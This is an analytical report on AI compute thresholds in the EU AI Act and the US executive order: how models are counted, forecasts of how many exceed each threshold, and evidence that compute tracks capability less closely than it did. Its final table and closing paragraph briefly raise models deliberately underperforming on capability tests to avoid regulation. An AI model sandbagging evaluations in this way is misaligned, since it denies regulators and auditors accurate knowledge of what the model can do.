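The company must then notify the Commission, possibly before training starts. With the notification, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can't argue that the model is a narrow tool, because the presumption only covers general-purpose models. A more promising argument is that the model is general but mediocre. For instance, the company may have used much of its compute on text in languages with little good training data, and the model may score well below the leading ones on standard tests.

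Timing is a difficulty because the company has no model to test before training and can only offer forecasts based on smaller models, like those OpenAI made for GPT-4.

The provider has to substantiate its arguments, and if the Commission finds that it hasn't, the model stays in the class with all the duties that follow. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of those duties even though the model's training compute has not changed. The 10^25 threshold therefore creates a rebuttable presumption, although press reports often treated it as a definition of systemic risk.

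### A model below the line

Training a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. But a better training method makes the model perform as well as the best on the market. It can operate other software, and 15,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as one with systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to cover. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute or the estimated cost, time or energy of training, and the kinds of input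 and output the model can handle. Recital 111 also lists the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

The compromise text that Kutterer analysed kept the November draft's figure of 10,000 business users. A model available to that many registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. In the example, this would support the Commission's case for putting the model in the class, but would not put it there automatically.

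Once a model is designated, its provider has the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold, and can later ask the Commission to reassess the model. The main difference is that the provider of a model above 10^25 must show that it doesn't belong in the class, whereas the Commission must make the case for including a model below the threshold. The Commission will often have to wait until people's use of the model reveals what it can do. By then, someone may already have misused it, or copied it if the provider published it for download.

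In theory, the notification duty in the December text could also apply to models below the compute threshold, because it covered any model with high-impact capabilities. But without agreed benchmarks, a provider could easily argue that its model fell just short of the most advanced ones.

### Hacker's objection

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, thought the threshold was too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, dated 10 December, Hacker (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower it tenfold, to 10^24, by delegated act, which would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's chatbot Bard. In his view, these models already demonstrated systemic risks.

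Hacker's main argument was that it costs less for one developer to fix a flaw in a foundation model than for a thousand customers to work around it, since the flaw passes into every product built on the model. He cited a study by the Future Society, a policy research group, which put the expected cost of compliance for models of about 10^24 operations at roughly 1% of total development costs. He thought any developer could afford that, including Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

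The study is evidence against the complaint that a lower threshold would overburden small companies, but it does not show that models trained with 10^24 operations are dangerous enough to justify the duties. Hacker listed hate speech, malware and biochemical terrorism among the risks, but his statement contains no test results for the three models he named.

He went further on open-source models, recommending a ban on the open release of highly capable ones, with 10^23 operations as an example threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, published five months earlier, had used more than that in training, so the ban would have covered a model that anyone could already download.

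Hacker and the Commission seem to have agreed on roughly which models the threshold would catch, but they disagreed about what the class was for. A threshold that catches between two and four models works as intended if the class is meant to contain the most advanced ones. If the class is meant to contain every model that could do serious harm across the EU, catching so few is enough only if the next tier of models is safe, which nobody had established.

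A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, had proposed that the main test for the stricter tier be a model's demonstrated impact on society rather than compute. Impact could be measured, for example, by the model's paying customers, the applications built on it or the number of queries it receives. The AI Office would set the threshold, and could use other measures if nobody found a good way to measure impact in time. Negotiators instead put compute in the article and left the number of users to the annex.

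### Why ten times lower than the American threshold?

The best-documented explanation for the difference is that the Commission wanted its threshold to cover the frontier models of the day, while American officials, according to an anonymous account in TIME, wanted theirs to exclude those models. The highest power of ten that includes GPT-4 is 10^25, and the lowest that excludes it is 10^26, so officials with the same estimates but opposite aims would arrive at these two numbers.

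This does not explain why the EU draft had 10^26 on 28 November. The presidency may have copied the American figure as a placeholder, or to keep the two laws consistent, before anyone checked which models it would cover. The change to 10^25 came too quickly for new research on risk to be a likely cause.

The other amendments suggest a more specific reason. When the drafters removed the business-user presumption, compute became the only automatic way into the systemic-risk class. With a threshold of 10^26, that class would have started out empty. The drafters had also just limited the duty to evaluate models to that class, so no developer would have had to evaluate anything. Parliament had wanted duties on all foundation models and would have found this very hard to accept. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) describes the tiers as a compromise between the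 Parliament's position and that of the three opposing governments, and a lower threshold would fit such a compromise. But this explanation is an inference from the order of the drafts, and no negotiator is on record as giving it.

There is slightly firmer evidence that the Parliament was winning concessions in this part of the text. The presidency had told ambassadors that it intended to insist on implementing acts, which give governments more say, but might have to concede delegated acts to the Parliament. By 6 December, the article containing the threshold provided for a delegated act.

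A wish to protect European developers is a poor explanation for the change from 10^26 to 10^25. It would be a reason to reject 10^24, but a government that wanted to keep Mistral out of the class would have done better to leave the threshold at 10^26. The EU's wider legal powers don't explain the change either, since the legislators could have attached the Act's stricter duties to either number.

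## Counts and forecasts of the models each threshold covers

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, about four known models had been trained with that much compute, and none had reached the American threshold of 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the European threshold and two above the American one.

### Counts from 2023 to 2025

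*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses yearly totals from Epoch AI's data. The last row below comes from Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the only known one when President Biden signed the order. GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra had also passed that level by the end of 2023. In 2024, developers announced about two such models a month.

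The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The others come from xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu) and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Epoch's page still gave the total as 33 in November 2026, though its newest entries date from mid-2025. Policy writers still use the old figure. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, cited the June 2025 count eleven months later and added that only "a handful" of models were thought to exceed 10^26. The current number is certainly higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

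Even the count of 33 is uncertain, because most developers no longer disclose their training compute. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for nine of the models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch included them because they perform well and their developers own enough chips to have passed the threshold. It also lists 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The count could therefore range from nine models, using only the high-precision estimates, to 55, including every doubtful case.

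At least two of the nine models are questionable entries. Inflection-2 is recorded at exactly 10^25 FLOP, but the EU's presumption applies only above that amount, and Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch added it.

The two models above 10^26 on Epoch's list are Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The figure for Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch's note gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the threshold. Grok-3 is more likely to be above it. Epoch considers its most confident records accurate within a factor of three, and a third of Grok-3's figure is still 1.5 × 10^26.

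Kumar and Manning also counted two models above 10^26 in April 2025. Their second model cannot have been Opus 4, which came out in May. It may have been GPT-4.5, which Epoch now estimates at 6.4 × 10^25.

The count for a past date can also rise later. Bas found seven models above 10^24 in Epoch's data in October 2023. When Kumar and Manning later used the database, it contained eight from before the end of 2022 and 19 from before the end of 2023.

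### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published their forecast in April 2025. Kumar did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The two used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because Epoch's records for that year were probably incomplete.

Their method starts with all the compute available for AI and divides it among models:

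1. They project how fast the total will grow. Spending on training in Epoch's data, measured in operations, had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast by Romeo Dean expected 3.4-fold growth in compute for all AI work. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which makes (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, experiments and other work.
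3. They assume that the largest run of the year takes between 5% and 50% of all training compute. In the past the share had mostly been between 10% and 50%. GPT-3, for example, took 46% of the 2020 total.
4. They divide the training compute among size classes, each covering a factor of ten. In past years, each class had received roughly ten times as much compute as the class below it, so models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90%.
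5. They draw models at random within each class until its compute runs out, and then count how many exceed each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The third step strongly affects the result. If the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two models of that size can be trained that year, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

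| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. More models pass it each year than the year before, though the percentage growth slows.

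The number of models the EU regulates may differ from these forecasts. Some of the models counted will be sold only outside the EU, in China for example, and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But the forecasts ignore modified versions of models, and a company that modifies someone else's model can acquire duties under the law. Epoch's database also leaves out obscure models, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to a lower bound.

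### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 historical counts fell inside its 90% intervals. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from those same years and some of the intervals are very wide. For models above 10^23 at the end of 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

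The later counts are a better test of the forecasts, though they cover a short period. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch counted 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest training run to match GPT-4o. The midpoint between their medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025 is 34, and Epoch's mid-2025 count was 33, but they already knew of about 30 of those models when they published.

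The forecast for the 10^26 FLOP threshold was seven models by the end of 2025. Epoch's published estimates place Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 above it, which would put the total at the bottom of the forecast's interval. Companies may well have released others without disclosing enough to estimate their compute. No complete count exists to compare with the forecast of 24 for the end of 2026.

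Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean had expected the share of computing power used for AI to grow 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 3.8-fold a year, slightly below the forecast's 4.1.

The 40% training share is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Final runs could have reached 40% of the company's total compute only if research and development used more than 80% of it. Kumar and Manning cite another Epoch model, which estimates that training used 90% of all AI compute that year. Because these estimates differ so much, the wide intervals deserve more attention than the medians.

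Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. Its researchers projected the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then used the historical pattern to place other models below it. They expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Their median forecast was 80 for the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47, and over 200 for 2030. The two studies use the same database, so a gap in the data would affect both.

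The counts and forecasts also depend on what is treated as one model. In its forecast, Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. But Epoch's list of 33 models has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, though it says o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

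A regulator could avoid the rising count by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Suppose that developers release ten models every year. The largest uses 3 × 10^25 operations in the first year, and each of the others uses half as much as the one above it. Every year, all ten sizes grow fourfold. This is how many of each year's releases three different thresholds would catch:

| Year | Largest run | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | At least a tenth of the largest run |
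|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | | 30 | 16 | 20 |

Fourfold growth is two doublings, so two more of the ten models pass the 10^25 threshold each year until all ten do. The regulator's workload grows fivefold even though the industry releases no more models than before. The moving threshold always covers the top four models.

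Kumar and Manning found the same pattern in their simulations. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35, so an agency could have many fewer or many more than 15 models to examine in a given year.

The moving threshold keeps the workload steady but exempts increasingly large models. In year 5 of the example, the threshold is 7.7 × 10^26 operations, so it does not cover a model trained with 4.8 × 10^26, although a model of that size was the largest in the world two years earlier. Kumar and Manning therefore thought the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models.

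A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run can also rise suddenly. Before Grok-3, the largest known run was Gemini Ultra's, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch's list reach that level. New models trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen below it and avoided the extra duties.

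A rule could instead cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI similarly now calls a model frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when released, and previously used the ten largest. Legislators would have no better reason than researchers for choosing five or ten, and a developer could not be sure of its model's rank without knowing how much compute its rivals had used.

### Was Clark right?

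In March 2024, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected when it drafted the law. He also guessed that Mistral had already trained a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He was probably right, since Epoch later estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The number of models above the threshold rose about eightfold in the eighteen months after the deal, which supports the part of his prediction about AI systems. The evidence for the part about companies is weaker. The number of developers with models above 10^25 rose from three at the end of 2023 to 12 by mid-2025, but some of those 12 may not offer their models in the EU.

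The EU does not seem to have published a figure for how many models it expected the threshold to cover. Hacker's December 2023 estimate of two to four models was for the number covered at the time, not a forecast. The legislators had also allowed for the threshold to be changed. Clark was right that 10^25 would soon cover many more models than it did when the EU chose it, but it is unknown whether this surprised the Commission. By 2025 the Commission's research centre was getting advice on the subject. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended regular reviews of the threshold.

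Few of the models counted so far have had to meet the Act's full requirements, because nearly all the models on Epoch's list were on the market before August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### What companies have told governments

Providers' notifications to the European Commission could replace many of these estimates, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. No notification or official list appears to be public yet. For *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had to infer that two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, were probably models with systemic risk, based on their size, technical advances and leading position.

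The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, evidently has its own list. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That total includes providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so it does not show how many companies have models above 10^25.

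Less information is public about the American threshold. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes a mandatory survey that the Commerce Department sent to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, but the companies' names and answers do not seem to be public. Heim and Koessler knew of no model above 10^26 in May 2024. President Trump revoked the order about four weeks before xAI released Grok-3, so no model known to exceed the threshold came out while the order was in force. But Epoch estimates that Grok-3 trained for roughly 100 days, so xAI must have begun training it under the order and should have reported it to the government.

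## Measurements of whether compute still tracks capability

Counting models above a threshold is useful only if those models most need attention. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish also thought compute tracked progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expected. McCandlish was the second author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper. Its first author, Jared Kaplan, made a similar argument in an article published the same day.

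Compute thresholds suited how companies built models in 2023. Under what Caputo (2025) calls the "pretraining paradigm," developers improved their models mainly by making the pre-training run larger. Outsiders could track the chips and energy this required, and scaling laws gave a rough estimate of how large an advance to expect. Since then, developers have found better training methods and ways of improving a model that add little or nothing to the count of operations.

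### What a 2023 threshold is worth today

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance, such as a certain loss on a standard text, and comparing the compute that models from different years needed to reach it. If a model from 2020 needed 10^23 operations and one from 2022 needed a quarter of that, the compute requirement halved every year.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in a 2024 paper that Heim and Koessler cite, analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, the three years since October 2023 contain 4.5 halvings:

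10^26 × 2^4.5 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27

A model trained today with 10^26 operations should therefore perform like one trained with 2.3 × 10^27 operations by the methods of 2023. That is over 100 times GPT-4's estimated compute, compared with less than five times when President Biden signed the order. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Compute needed halves every | 10^25 today, in 2023 terms | 10^26 today, in 2023 terms |
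|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 8 months | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 5 months | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

At the middle rate, even a model just below the European threshold is now more capable than a model at the American threshold would have been in 2023. These figures extend a trend beyond its underlying data and measure how well models predict text, not how dangerous the models are.

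Some newer estimates are much higher. A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, groups models by capability and measures how quickly the compute needed for each group falls. For one group, it fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or more than 3,000-fold, even with Grok-3 excluded. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because its results varied too widely and depended too much on choices that should not matter.

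The critic seems right, at least about extending such a rate over several years. A 60-fold gain each year would compound to a 216,000-fold gain after three years. Matching GPT-4's performance would then take about 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in three days. Part of the explanation may be that catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

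The data also matter, and newer recipes are not always better. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written mostly by Claude and revised by its human author, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. This is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a single yearly rate can mislead, because two developers working at the same time may need very different amounts of compute.

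### Reinforcement learning after the main run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how much this can add to a model's capability.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, that took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built from V3 that reasons at length before answering. One experimental version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

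DeepSeek later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. Adding this 5% brings R1's total to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably exceeded 10^25, so a threshold at that level would separate two models that were about equally good at these problems.

The EU's count includes reinforcement learning, and the American order's phrase "was trained" would naturally cover it too. Including it hardly changes the total for R1, but it may matter more for later models, since developers have been spending more on this stage. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. If that share keeps growing, the operation count will reflect more of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

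Data from the largest American developers point the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pre-training losses and discussed those that OpenAI had released in November. He compared both with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives these figures:

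| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, but within each company, models with almost identical losses had very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a ranking based on the pre-training scaling laws would have put the two in the wrong order.

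GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a better model than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that it took less compute to train. According to Epoch, OpenAI could get improvements faster by expanding post-training on a smaller model than on one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. It was describing a change in where additional compute helped most, not an end to the benefits of scale.

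### More computation at the time of use

A trained model can also do better if it uses more computation on each question, either by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by answering many times and picking the most common result. When DeepSeek had its experimental reasoning model answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This took 64 times as much computation per problem but no further training.

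The American order of 2023 counted only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it after deployment. The EU's count also stops at deployment, but it includes similar computation done earlier, for instance when a model writes answers that will be used to train it or another model.

It is difficult to assign a model one level of capability because what it can do also depends on how it is used. A user who pays for 64 attempts can solve more problems than one who pays for a single attempt with the same model. Users can also give a model documents that were not in its training data, such as specialised biological data, without increasing its training compute.

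### Distillation from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions. One student, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6% on AIME. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

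The EU exempts the teacher's training, so the teacher adds to the student's total only the operations it uses to write unpublished examples. If each of the 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, a teacher using 37 billion parameters per token would need about 3 × 10^20 operations to write them, or a ten-thousandth of what V3's pre-training took. The student thus benefits from the teacher's training while its own total barely increases. The American order did not address distillation.

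Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained, so a compute threshold may still catch the first model with a new ability. It is less useful for finding the models later distilled from that one.

### Most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26

McCandlish's disclosure, posted on X, covered most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In many cases the total was well below 10^26. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

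*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Leaving out post-training therefore can't explain low totals.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov guessed from prices and hardware that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so the disclosure suggests that even careful outside estimates can be several times too high. This makes Epoch's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 more doubtful, although the statement did not cover that 2025 model.

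In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that later models would be "much bigger", according to a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Those later models may well have been bigger, but most of the ones released in 2026 still did not reach 10^26.

The disclosure also allows a rough check on the estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. At least one Claude model advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26, and it was surely better than Grok-3. The compute needed for Grok-3's performance therefore fell by a factor of at least 4.6 in at most 22 months, which means it halved at least every ten months. This fits the older estimate of eight months, though Epoch's figure could be three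 times too high, and Anthropic may have been more efficient than xAI from the start.

机器之心 reports a stronger claim from Kaplan that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on its internal research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

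Anthropic as a whole still depends on enormous amounts of compute, but the size of one training run no longer shows this. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a training run of 10^26 operations now costs about $35 million in chip time, it would account for less than half a percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the money goes to serving customers.

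One reader, backslashN, worried that international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters would fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters could train dangerous models. Another, Nesov, thought this depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Monitoring could then work for the most capable models, at least until the next improvement in methods.

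### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Sara Hooker predicted much of this in July 2024, while leading the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) wrote that nobody had justified either 10^25 or 10^26, and that it was "very hard to trace" how thresholds had spread so quickly. She had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that mentioned 10^26 as an example. The two positions are compatible because the earlier paper did not recommend the number, but she was closer to the number's history than her essay suggests.

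Her first premise is that larger models are not reliably better. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates with over 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. However, these examples compare models by parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still did better with less compute, but the reversal is less dramatic than the parameter counts suggest, and both models were far below either threshold.

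The second premise is that many improvements add few or no training operations. Hooker listed step-by-step reasoning, access to tools, retrieval of outside documents and distillation, and cited an estimate that some such methods improved a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. DeepSeek's results and OpenAI's reasoning models have since confirmed this premise.

She also argued that scientists cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss, often based on fewer than 100 models, but legislators need to predict specific dangers at scales several orders of magnitude larger. She noted exceptions such as writing code, where performance had followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude. Her argument weakens the case for any particular threshold more than the case for measuring compute, because a regulator who does not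 know where danger starts may still want to examine the largest models first.

Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below 10^25 operations. In 2024 no known model had reached the American threshold, so Hooker argued that the government was focusing on hypothetical risks while existing models caused harm. This is partly a disagreement about priorities. The order's reporting rule was about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and other rules could cover most of the harms she named.

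Training compute is also difficult to count. The laws did not specify how to treat several models working together, or a model that one company trains and another improves. Some models route each token to only a few of their specialised parts, and Hooker recommended counting the training of all the parts. A developer could also avoid the order's lower biological threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. One protein model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming to present much more risk than its predecessors. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have answered some of these questions, so the objection is now weaker in Europe.

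Finally, Hooker thought a fixed number was unsuitable for a quantity that changes so quickly. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol because human bodies stay much the same. For AI, she proposed examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures of risk. Regulators would always have some current models to examine, and the cut-off would adjust automatically. But they would first need to collect those measures for every model, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

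### Was the change gradual?

Heim and Koessler replied later the same month that Hooker's essay raised relevant problems but "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They argued that because compute is a crude proxy, it should be used only as an initial filter, but that its crudeness was not a reason to abandon it.

They made two predictions that later evidence can test. They expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, the change would be gradual. They also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

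The first prediction has held up poorly, because progress sped up suddenly by the standards of a regulator who needs years to change a rule. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, three months before Heim and Koessler's paper came out and roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible improvement in pre-training loss.

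The second prediction is harder to judge. GPT-4.5's better pre-training added 10 points over GPT-4o, while o1's post-training added more than that and o3's added about twice as much. But nobody has shown that post-training can make up for a difference of several orders of magnitude in compute. Heim and Koessler also noted that some post-training methods work better on larger models. Anthropic's results are consistent with that, since the released model with the lowest pre-training loss, Fable 5.2, also has the highest capability score.

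The relationship between loss and capability has continued to change since 2024, when capability rose while loss barely moved. According to 机器之心, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in capability scores.

A threshold of 10^26, used as an initial filter, now misses most of one leading developer's new models, and a threshold of 10^25 would catch more of them. Anthropic has recommended the lower threshold for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently. Hooker was right that the numbers would quickly become outdated, but regulators still need something they can check before a model exists, as her critics argued, and none of the alternatives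 fully provides it.

### Other things a regulator could measure

| Measure | Effort | When it is available | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Before training | Split or reclassify the work, or distil from a larger model |
| Pre-training loss | Low for the developer | After pre-training | Make the loss look worse and recover in post-training |
| Capability tests | High | During and after training | Choose easy tests, or have the model underperform |
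| Effective compute | High, with no agreed method | After training | Depends on the test behind it |
| Number of users | Low after release | After release | Keep the model inside the company |
| Developer spending | Low if accounts are reliable | From budgets or past accounts | Spread costs among partners or subsidiaries |

Capability tests are expensive, and they can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, because a slightly different prompt might reveal it. Kaplan is less worried than Heim and Koessler that companies will train models to do badly on these tests. A developer that wants a low score on a broad index must either sell a visibly worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could discover the lie.

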